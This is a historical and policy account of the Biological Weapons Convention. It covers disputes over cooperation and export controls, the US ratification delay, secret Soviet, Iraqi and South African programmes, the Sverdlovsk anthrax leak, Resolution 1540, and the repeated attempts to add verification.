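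A difference between the BWC and the NPT partly explains the later disagreement over cooperation. Under the NPT, most countries gave up nuclear weapons while five kept theirs, so help with nuclear energy compensated the others for an unequal deal. Jenni Rissanen of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out that the BWC imposes the same obligations on everyone. Rich countries could therefore see cooperation as a useful extra, while poorer ones came to see it as what they were owed in return for joining.

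Article X requires the parties to exchange equipment and information and to avoid hampering one another's economic development when they carry out the treaty. But Article III forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons, so an exporter that doubts a buyer's purpose may refuse a sale. A buyer with a genuine vaccine project may then complain under Article X, and the treaty appoints no one to decide between them.

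Many exporting countries coordinate their export controls through an informal arrangement called the Australia Group. Critics regard these controls as discriminatory because they fall mainly on poorer countries and those outside Western alliances. In the 1990s some states wanted to abolish all restrictions on trade between parties to the BWC, and others wanted a body to rule on refused sales. Exporting countries wanted to keep making these decisions themselves. Both sides generally accepted that export controls could help prevent proliferation, but they disagreed about who should apply them and whether they would still be needed if inspections were added to the treaty. The dispute may have slowed the talks on inspections.

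Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have since argued that American sanctions violate Article X by keeping medical and biological supplies from them. The governments they accuse reply that they already provide a great deal of assistance and do not block legitimate trade. It is hard to say who is right, because the treaty does not specify how much cooperation is enough and the parties have supplied little evidence. In 2011 they encouraged one another to report on their cooperation every two years, but by 2024 only 12 states, the European Union and one international partnership had submitted reports, 39 in total.

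Cooperation can arouse suspicion. In 2022, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of running biological weapons laboratories. Several governments replied that American support for Ukrainian public health laboratories was the kind of cooperation Article X calls for. They feared that such accusations would discourage other partnerships.

The parties agreed in 2022 to create a mechanism for cooperation, but did not agree on what it should do. Iran and other non-aligned states favoured a committee like the one they had sought in the 1990s. Some of them had wanted that earlier committee to have the power to judge whether states were meeting their obligations. Most proposals were more modest. Canada and the Philippines suggested a steering group of 20 members and a voluntary fund, which would arrange assistance but not rule on refused sales. The plan appeared to have broad support in December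 2024, but the parties could not reach consensus on it.

### Tear gas, herbicides and the American delay

The BWC could take effect only after 22 states had ratified it, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, the three states that kept its official documents. By December 1974 about 36 states had ratified it. Britain and the Soviet Union were ready but were waiting for the United States so that all three could ratify together. The US Senate was holding up the treaty because of a dispute about the use of chemicals in Vietnam.

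The United States had helped to launch the Geneva Protocol in 1925, but opponents lobbied hard against it and the Senate never voted on it. President Truman withdrew it from the Senate, along with other inactive treaties, after the Second World War. In 1966 Hungary charged that American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam violated the Protocol, and the United States replied that the Protocol did not cover them. Myrdal argued that allowing milder chemicals in war could lead to the use of worse ones, and that an army's use of tear gas differed from police use of it to control a riot. In December 1969 the General Assembly condemned the use of all chemical and biological agents in international conflicts, by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. Only Australia and Portugal voted with the United States.

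In 1970 Britain moved closer to its ally's position while maintaining that the Protocol covered tear gas, as it had said in 1930. It said that CS, the newer riot gas, was not harmful to humans and so fell outside the ban.

Nixon sent the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate in August 1970, with the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The next February his Secretary of State, William Rogers, urged him to stop using herbicides in Vietnam at once. Rogers thought the Senate would then consent, as he explained in the State Department's *The Geneva Protocol* (1971). But in April Senator Fulbright asked Nixon to drop the understanding, or to delay the Protocol until he could. When Nixon submitted the BWC in August 1972, Fulbright's committee held it back too, so the dispute over chemical weapons delayed a treaty that diplomats had limited to biological weapons in order to reach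 agreement.

The White House was in no hurry. In 1972 Kissinger had Guhin draft a memorandum advising Nixon to keep the right to use both chemicals first. According to the State Department's list of the documents, Kissinger wrote on the draft that it should wait for the next session of Congress, and he never sent it to Nixon.

By 1974 Kissinger was advising President Ford to compromise. He reported that only four of the Protocol's 98 parties had sided with the United States on the two chemicals, while 52 had expressly disagreed. The Pentagon still wanted to keep them for future wars, but the State Department and the arms control agency were prepared to give up most uses. Kissinger proposed renouncing most first use as national policy without conceding that the Protocol required it. That way, the United States would not have to admit that its conduct in Vietnam had been illegal.

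Iklé presented the compromise on 10 December. American forces would use herbicides only to clear vegetation in and around their bases. They would use tear gas only defensively to save lives, such as when controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrews or stopping attackers hiding behind civilians. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously six days later. Ford signed the ratifications on 22 January 1975, and the BWC entered into force on 26 March, when the three governments had completed ratification.

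The senators had asked Iklé whether a later president could allow wider use of the chemicals. He said no formal legal obstacle would prevent it. But the Senate's consent rested on this policy, and he thought abandoning it would have such grave political consequences that no president was likely to try. Ford put the policy into an executive order on 8 April, two days before the United States formally joined the Geneva Protocol.

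## Secret weapons programmes after the ban

When the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in March 1975, the Soviet Union was already breaking it by building the largest biological weapons programme in history. South Africa later broke the treaty too, and Iraq made biological weapons after signing it but before ratifying it. These cases are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the treaty restrained governments.

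### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet programme began in 1928, the year the country joined the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol banned only the use of biological weapons, so the programme was lawful for more than four decades. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that Soviet forces were "fully prepared" to answer a germ attack in kind. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), other leaders considered this a gross indiscretion because it contradicted the Soviet propaganda that only capitalist states had such weapons.

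By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was producing little, and some officials in the Ministry of Defence thought that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's advisers were saying much the same about the American programme, but the Soviet leadership decided to expand its own. Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, months after Soviet and American diplomats had submitted their common treaty text in August. Zilinskas dates the decision to some time between 1969 and 1971. The new programme was to use genetic engineering, which Western scientists were just developing.

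The Soviet Ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health each ran part of the programme. A fourth part belonged to Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology concern but took orders from a directorate of the General Staff. The disguise was convincing because the country had a large, genuine industry that grew microbes to make medicines and food supplements. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across the four branches, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar total of five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. The programme kept seven or eight plants in reserve, ready to start mass production within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Much of the programme therefore consisted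 of capacity to make weapons, which is easier to pass off as peaceful than a stockpile.

### The scientists who lobbied for it

The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov did more than any other scientist to win support for the expansion. He joined the Communist Party at 28, became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was well behind Western biology, and he feared that genetic engineering would widen the gap.

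Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected from the programme, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled his memorandum on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but knew of it from friends in the Academy. He was sure that senior colleagues must have backed Ovchinnikov, including the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh.

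Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not certain the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg, his co-author on a 2012 history of the programme, that Ovchinnikov cared little about weapons and wanted influence and money to distribute. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute praised him for persuading the leadership to invest in what the director called biosecurity.

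Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the armed forces, because the Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the General Staff. General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, had run the biological programme since 1954 and had to defend it against colleagues who considered it useless. Ovchinnikov's warning that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make weapons gave Smirnov a new argument for the programme.

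Ovchinnikov's campaign was much like Meselson's. Both men were eminent scientists who knew the few people able to decide, and both made arguments that suited officials' interests. Scientists with access to government can evidently promote a weapon as well as stop one. One difference was that opponents could answer Meselson, who debated the American programme's defenders in public and briefed reporters. A Soviet biologist who disagreed with Ovchinnikov depended on the state for his laboratory and probably never heard of the plan.

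### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. After reports reached the Western press in early 1980, American officials said that spores had leaked from a military laboratory in the city. Soviet officials blamed infected meat.

Meselson, who had campaigned for the American renunciation, tried for years to get independent scientists into Sverdlovsk. In August 1986 he got as far as Moscow, where four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak gave him the official account, which he recorded in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986). They said a meat-processing plant had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of animal feed made from slaughterhouse waste. Farmers and householders bought the feed in late March, their animals fell ill, and people ate the meat. The physicians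 counted 96 cases and 64 deaths. About 30 percent of the patients worked at one ceramics factory, and the physicians pointed to a delivery of cattle carcasses there. They also said no military personnel had fallen ill.

The story was detailed, and anthrax was common among livestock in the region. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk told Meselson he had noticed nothing extraordinary. According to the National Security Archive, this increased Meselson's doubts about the American version. The professor may have been the exchange scientist named in Meselson's memorandum, who arrived only in mid-April, after the worst of the outbreak had begun.

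Two of the Soviet physicians toured the United States in 1988. Meselson and three future colleagues attended their talks and thought the physicians had made a plausible case that needed more evidence. An editorial in the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988), published in the same issue as an article by Meselson, went further and called the evidence for the American charges "largely discredited". Meselson had given the Soviet account too much credit, but he kept asking to check it on site.

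He got his chance after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the team's visits to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a list of 68 dead whose families the Russian government had compensated, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, various hospital lists, and the names and dates on gravestones. Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, to find out where each patient had been before falling ill.

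The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. It knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors, and mapped where they had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. The strip contained the ceramics factory. It also contained the laboratory's own housing and a neighbouring army base, where people had also died, contrary to what the physicians had said in 1986.

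Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training that began at the army base on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. According to records from the city's airport, the wind blew along the strip between those dates only on the Monday. In the rest of April, fewer than 2 percent of the readings showed such winds. Sheep and cows had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

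Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped into the air from the laboratory. Tainted meat could hardly explain why the human and animal cases lay along the direction of the wind on a single day. But the map could not show why the laboratory had the spores. Its officials said they had been improving a vaccine, and some Western scientists had pointed out during the controversy that a leak might have come from defensive research, which the BWC allows. The accident killed dozens of people but did not give foreign governments proof of a violation.

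### Defectors, denials and failed inspections

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from people inside it. American intelligence was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, according to the 2012 history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. In March 1990 Britain and the United States jointly asked the Soviet government to end the programme. By Leitenberg's count, their leaders and diplomats raised it again as many as fifteen times over the following year or so.

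Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied that the programme existed, but Politburo documents show that he knew about it. They also show that officials had been discussing it since November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems", and proposed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. Gorbachev was politically weak by 1990, and the military habitually lied to him and to the Politburo.

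He did agree to let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) is an account by a British microbiologist who took part in these visits and all the later ones. Negotiations over the arrangements gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials closed the plague laboratories to the visitors on the pretext of quarantine. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat now better known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors.

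In 1992, under American pressure, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty and that it had continued until March of that year. He promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak there in 1979. In May 1992 he was quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for it, though the head of his disarmament committee later expressed doubt.

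More defectors reported that work was continuing, and in September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement, usually called the trilateral agreement. It allowed visits to non-military biological sites at any time and was supposed to lead to visits to military ones. That November, Russia held an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, which was an early test of the agreement. American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on, and the inquiry found nothing wrong.

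Western teams made four more visits in October 1993 and January 1994, three to new sites and one to an institute they had already seen in 1991. At the new sites they found production halls and safety equipment far beyond what the current work required, but no conclusive proof of weapons. Russia insisted on return visits to three sites in America and one in Britain. The drug company Pfizer resisted opening its plants until Vice-President Al Gore intervened, and its anger later helped turn American industry against inspections.

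The talks ended without a single visit to a Russian military laboratory. When Russia finally described its past programme, in October 1994, it left out much of what the other two governments expected, and they did not press the matter. Washington had other business with Moscow that seemed easier to settle, and in April 1996 it left a letter from the Russian foreign minister unanswered. Kelly nonetheless considers the visits that did take place an achievement because they confirmed what Pasechnik had said. Western aid programmes later opened the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, but the three main military laboratories have stayed closed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and now maintains that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

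### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The records of the decision are still secret, and the scientists who have talked were not senior enough to know how their leaders reached it. Historians have proposed four main explanations.

Soviet leaders may not have believed that the United States had given up its weapons. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued in secret. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief. They had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that a covert biological programme was still running. They stopped only in mid-1971, when other parts of the government found out.

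The effect of this deception is disputed. The 2012 history said that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg, who co-wrote the book, told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if the false reports influenced what the programme made but not whether it existed. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers. The papers never mention the deception, but they begin only in 1986, so this proves little about 1971. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services would have known that the American programme had closed, while generals further down had no way to dispute reports that it was still running.

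Ovchinnikov's lobbying supports a second explanation, that scientists and officers wanted the programme to advance their own careers and institutes. Most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named him as its most influential advocate, though his death in 1988 made him convenient to blame. But only this explanation accounts for why the programme grew just when some Soviet generals, like American ones, doubted the value of germ weapons.

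The lack of inspections made it safer for the Soviet Union to sign the treaty and keep its weapons, and Zilinskas lists the good prospects for secrecy among the six factors behind the decision. But this does not explain why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons, since no other party was inspected either and most did not cheat.

The evidence for military doctrine is the thinnest. The Soviet General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in the late 1960s, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. Germ weapons unknown to the enemy might have helped in a long nuclear war or against China's huge population. Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. But the scientists who described these plans had heard about them from military colleagues. A large American study of Soviet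 strategy, based on interviews with senior planners in the early 1990s, never mentions biological weapons. Extreme secrecy may explain the omission, but generals who expected to use a weapon would normally have to plan for it.

The lobbying best explains the timing, and it probably succeeded because the generals were ready to believe that the Americans were cheating. Secrecy may also have prevented objections. A former Soviet negotiator had suggested to Meselson that a foreign ministry official could stop such a programme by warning of the damage if other countries found out. But so few civilians had clearance for the biological programme that such an official may never have taken part in the discussions.

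### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. Until then, it was supposed not to undermine the treaty's purpose but was not yet bound by the ban itself. It had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931 and openly broke the Protocol's ban on gas in its war with Iran. It expanded its biological programme during that war, and after invading Kuwait in 1990 it hurriedly loaded germs and toxins into bombs and missile warheads. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that these weapons were for retaliation if Baghdad came under nuclear attack.

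For four years Iraq denied having had an offensive programme, despite far more intrusive inspections than Russia ever accepted. Kelly, who also served as an inspector in Iraq, compares the two countries because each denied everything until a defector gave a credible account, then admitted only part of it. The inspectors in Iraq deserve slightly more credit than this comparison gives them. They had found that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological agents. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also put the agents into weapons, which it said it had secretly destroyed in 1991.

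South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and began a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. An army doctor, Wouter Basson, ran it through front companies that posed as private laboratories. The generals said they feared chemical attacks by Cuban and Soviet-backed forces in Angola, but much of the biological work served the covert killing of opponents of apartheid. The government closed the project in the early 1990s, and in 1994 Britain and the United States privately confronted it with their concerns. The public learned the details largely by accident, after police arrested Basson in a drugs case in 1997 and found trunks of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid era, held hearings on them the next year.

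### Possession, use and concealment

In all three countries, the ban on possession failed to stop a government that wanted the weapons. Most other governments that had such weapons gave them up. Bertherat and colleagues report that outsiders have suspected 44 states of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, and that 18 of these probably never had a programme. Most of those that did had abandoned it by the time they joined the BWC, so joining may often have formalised a decision the government had already made. These counts miss any programme that nobody has found, and the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years.

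The evidence on use is more encouraging but harder to interpret. There is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union using its biological weapons after 1972, but it had built them for a major war that never happened. Iraq is more informative because it had biological weapons ready in 1991 and did not use them, even though it was losing a war. Its government had gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens, so it is unlikely to have held back out of disgust. Fear of American or Israeli retaliation is a simpler explanation. South Africa's programme supplied poisons for assassination, so any restraint it showed was limited to the battlefield.

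No government has left the BWC or claimed a right to biological weapons, although the treaty allows withdrawal. North Korea, by contrast, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear bombs. The governments that violated the biological ban evidently thought that admitting to the weapons would do them more harm than lying.

The treaty made biological weapons less useful to the Soviet Union, which kept them but had to hide them. Nobody can deter an enemy with a weapon the enemy does not know about, and a secret programme cannot openly train troops or win prestige. Secrecy also protected the programme from critics at home and made it harder to end, as Yeltsin discovered when the officers who ran it ignored his promises.

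### Aum Shinrikyo and Resolution 1540

Reputation matters less to people who do not want governments' approval. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world, recruited science graduates and tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died in these attacks, which failed because the cult's scientists made mistakes rather than because scruples held them back. Aum also made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

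Asahara's followers did not see themselves as a responsible government or a civilised army, so the norm against germ warfare did little to restrain them. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, writing in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, therefore recommend different approaches to states and to groups like Aum. States have too much money and expertise for others to deny them the weapons, so policy should aim to change what they want. Groups like Aum may want mass death for its own sake, but they usually have fewer resources, so denying them materials, equipment and skilled help is more practical.

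Article IV of the BWC required parties to ban biological weapons on their territory, but it did not bind states outside the treaty, and many parties had not passed adequate laws. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the discovery of a Pakistani-led network that sold nuclear technology. The resolution obliges every UN member to ban non-state groups by law from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials at home and at the border. States report on their laws to a committee of the Council.

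The resolution covers more countries than the BWC and is legally binding on all of them, but it leaves each government to write its own laws and sets no penalty for weak laws. Enforcement is also a problem. In 1982 Japan made producing biological weapons a crime, yet its police did not raid Aum's main compound until two days after the subway attack.

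## Verification and the attempts to add it to the convention

Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, a drugs arrest exposed South Africa's, and inspections after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had no procedure of their own for finding such programmes. They have been trying to create one since 1991, and they abandoned a nearly complete text in 2001.

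### What verification can do

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties are complying with a treaty. Transparency only requires a state to tell others what it is doing. For example, a government is being transparent when it publishes a list of its laboratories, but verification requires an authorized party to compare that list with the actual laboratories and decide whether any differences matter.

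Verification cannot provide certainty. In 1988 the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze suggested a more modest standard for nuclear treaties, under which verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. Inspectors can miss small violations under this standard as long as they catch large ones. Even this is hard to achieve with biological weapons, because a country can grow a large stock from a small sample and may need little time to do it.

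CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) points out that doubling spending on verification does not double confidence that states are complying. Governments have to make a political choice about how much doubt to accept.

### How inspectors check the chemical ban

Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) starts with declarations. Each party tells the OPCW, the treaty's organisation in The Hague, about any chemical weapons and weapons plants it has, and about civilian factories that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts. The OPCW employs about 500 people, including inspectors who check the declarations on site. Inspectors monitored the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes, until the United States destroyed its last chemical munitions in July 2023. They also make around 200 routine inspections of civilian plants in a normal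 year, comparing the records with the equipment and checking that nobody is making forbidden chemicals.

Routine inspections cover only the sites states have declared. If a party suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment, but must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

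No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that inspectors would find nothing and so appear to clear a guilty state, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

Chemical companies helped design these rules. They met government negotiators at a conference in Canberra in 1989, hosted trial inspections and pressed for protection of their trade secrets. They wanted to distance themselves from gas warfare. They also had a commercial motive, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. American manufacturers therefore lobbied the Senate to approve it.

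Even this system can miss weapons that a state does not declare. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. A few months later someone used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. The OPCW's confirmation did not prove that Russia had declared everything.

The parties to the BWC could not copy the verification system used for chemical weapons. Chemical inspectors can compare the amount of a substance that enters a plant with the amount that leaves it, and ask about any shortfall. CBW Events explains that this works poorly for living organisms because they reproduce and die. A laboratory can destroy a culture before a visit and regrow it afterwards from a sample too small to notice.

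### From the expert study to the draft protocol

In 1991 the BWC's parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the scientific and technical aspects of verification. The group had to consider ways to establish whether a state held agents of types or in quantities it could not justify, and whether it had weapons designed to deliver them. Both questions come from Article I. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011) says that they are still valid and that some aspects of compliance are easier to verify than others.

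The experts reported in September 1993. They assessed 21 measures. Inspectors could carry out some of these from a distance, such as reading scientific publications and studying satellite images. Others, such as interviewing staff, auditing records and taking samples, required access to the site. No measure was enough by itself, but the group concluded that some would strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events, nobody has examined the technical side of the question as thoroughly since.

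A new body, the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001.

| Measure | What the draft protocol would have required | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yearly reports on defence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and other relevant sites | Smaller defence facilities were exempt |
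| Random visits | Short visits by small teams to declared sites, to encourage accurate declarations | About two weeks' notice, with the host controlling access |
| Clarification | Questions about doubtful or missing declarations, followed if necessary by a visit | The host could decline some visits |
| Investigations | Short-notice inspection of a suspect site, or of an area where someone might have used a weapon | A suspect site could be inspected only if a majority of the council members voting agreed |
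| Organisation | A permanent staff and an executive council, as under the CWC | Much smaller than the OPCW |

On 25 July 2001, after dozens of delegations had spoken in favour of finishing the work, the American ambassador Donald Mahley told the group that the United States could not support the text and that further drafting would not make it acceptable. The group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. CBW Events notes that several delegations wanted to continue without the United States. That December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference then under way adjourned for a year.

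The other states might not have agreed even if the United States had stayed. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who attended the last stages of the talks, later recalled wide differences on many fundamental issues. Once the talks had failed, states could support a protocol without having to accept its obligations, and Dando and Whitby (2025) observe that some states that had seemed to delay the negotiations then became keen advocates of verification.

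### The American objections

The United States rejected the protocol, arguing mainly that it would not catch cheats, would endanger trade secrets, and would expose American defences against biological attack.

#### Catching cheats

A government with a secret programme could leave the site off its declaration, and random visits would never reach it. If it hid the work inside a declared vaccine plant, the staff would have two weeks to clean up before a visit, and the visitors would see equipment that had a peaceful use. A report that found nothing wrong might then give other states false confidence.

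Supporters of the protocol replied that random visits were meant to make false declarations riskier, not to find weapons. A cheating state would have to invent a peaceful purpose for a site and keep its records, staff and equipment consistent with that purpose for years. Investigations could also reach undeclared sites. The Western visits to Soviet and Russian institutes offer some support for both sides. The visitors noticed suspicious excess capacity but found no conclusive proof, and they knew where to look largely because of a defector.

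The United States was right that the protocol would probably not have proved a violation. Its argument that this was a reason to have no protocol was less persuasive, because visits could have made cheating harder even without proving anything. American negotiators had also weakened the text by resisting more intrusive visits.

#### Trade secrets

A microbial strain or a method of growing it can be extremely valuable to a drug company. Inspectors might learn the method by looking at the equipment, or carry the strain away in a sample. American drug companies also still resented the Russian visits to Pfizer. Unlike the chemical manufacturers, they would not lose trade if their country stayed out.

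The draft addressed much of this. The host would have controlled access during random visits and could have refused sampling, and the new organisation would have had confidentiality rules. Drug companies already let in national regulators, who saw far more. But a company can hold its own regulator to account more easily than it can a foreign inspector who might later work for a competitor.

Negotiators could reduce the risk to trade secrets only by restricting what visitors saw, and each restriction made the visits less likely to detect cheating. The American government could then criticise the same text as both too intrusive and not intrusive enough. These criticisms are consistent, because a weak inspection can still reveal a secret, but it would be very hard to write a protocol that satisfied both.

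#### Biodefence

The Pentagon feared that declarations and visits would show an enemy which diseases American troops were protected against. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the results of particular studies, but a weaker one for withholding the existence of a programme. Britain also had a substantial biodefence programme, yet it was among the protocol's main supporters.

The secret American projects, such as the replica bomblet, became public six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, which might have required it to report such work. The exemption American officials wanted would have covered these projects, though this does not show that they rejected the protocol to hide them. Any other government could claim the same exemption, and a state with an offensive programme would be especially likely to do so.

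#### Politics and the lack of an alternative

Some officials opposed the protocol for broader reasons. An Arms Control Association article quotes former State Department official Avis Bohlen as saying that John Bolton, who oversaw the rejection, "didn't want any more arms control agreements". But the same article describes the Bush administration's insistence on effective verification as a return to the original philosophy of arms control. Ideology also doesn't fully explain the policy, because it continued under Barack Obama, a very different president. *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) reported that his administration's plan for strengthening the BWC also left out the protocol.

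The more damaging criticism is that, according to Dando and Whitby, nobody went on to study alternatives seriously. They say the administration had been divided over whether verification was possible. The stalemate lasted two decades.

### Confidence-building measures

Without a protocol, the BWC's parties have relied on confidence-building measures, yearly forms they began exchanging in 1987. The forms cover laboratories, research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease, national laws and past weapons programmes. A government that reads them over several years can notice, for example, that a neighbour has opened a laboratory, and ask about it.

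Many states file their annual forms irregularly or not at all. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study for SIPRI (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), reports that 136 of the 189 parties had filed at least once since 2020. Only 60 had filed every year, and 35 had never filed. But participation is improving. By 9 December 2025, the BWC's support unit had received 117 forms for that year, the sixth record year in a row.

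States that do not file may have nothing to hide. Smith and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to a lack of staff and the difficulty of collecting information from several ministries. Bhutan told other delegations in Geneva in August 2025 that a lack of resources was the main obstacle. A small country with no high-security laboratories may also see little reason to spend weeks on a form just to report that it has none.

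Filing also doesn't show that a state is honest. The Soviet Union took part from the start while running its secret programme, and the United States left out the projects that became public in 2001. Nobody has the job of checking the forms, and many are not public. Governments disagree about whether filing is voluntary or a political commitment. Some have proposed making it compulsory, which would produce more forms but would not make them more reliable unless someone could check them.

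### The Working Group of 2022–2026

The deadlock eased in 2022. Dando and Whitby credit a change in the American position at that year's review conference, where the United States acknowledged that the parties had to consider how to better assure one another of compliance. The conference created a Working Group with seven topics, including verification, and asked it to design two new mechanisms.

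One mechanism would advise the parties on science. Every party could send experts to a Review Group, and a smaller committee of up to 25 people would write reports. The other is the mechanism for peaceful cooperation that the parties failed to agree on in 2024. Neither would verify anything. Many poorer countries want the cooperation and many richer ones want the scientific advice, so neither mechanism is likely to pass without the other.

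The Working Group's draft report proposes only one step on verification: another working group, open to all parties, that would study possible measures for 20 days a year. CBW Events gives an early estimate of its cost as $600,000 a year, about 30 percent of the BWC's current budget. Inspections would cost far more. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, expects any new organisation to be at least a decade away, even if states began negotiating a legal agreement immediately.

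Delegates disagree about what a verification system should check and whether it should be binding. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others objected, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some also wanted to verify Article X's promise of peaceful cooperation, and others pointed to further prohibitions elsewhere in the treaty. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as people.

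The draft refers to "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase from 2022 that left open whether any measures would be binding. Some governments think verification without legal force is worthless, while others would combine binding inspections with voluntary measures. In August 2026, the United States again questioned the references to legally binding measures. India asked for any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. It also complained that contributions to the proposed cooperation fund, originally expected from every party, had become voluntary.

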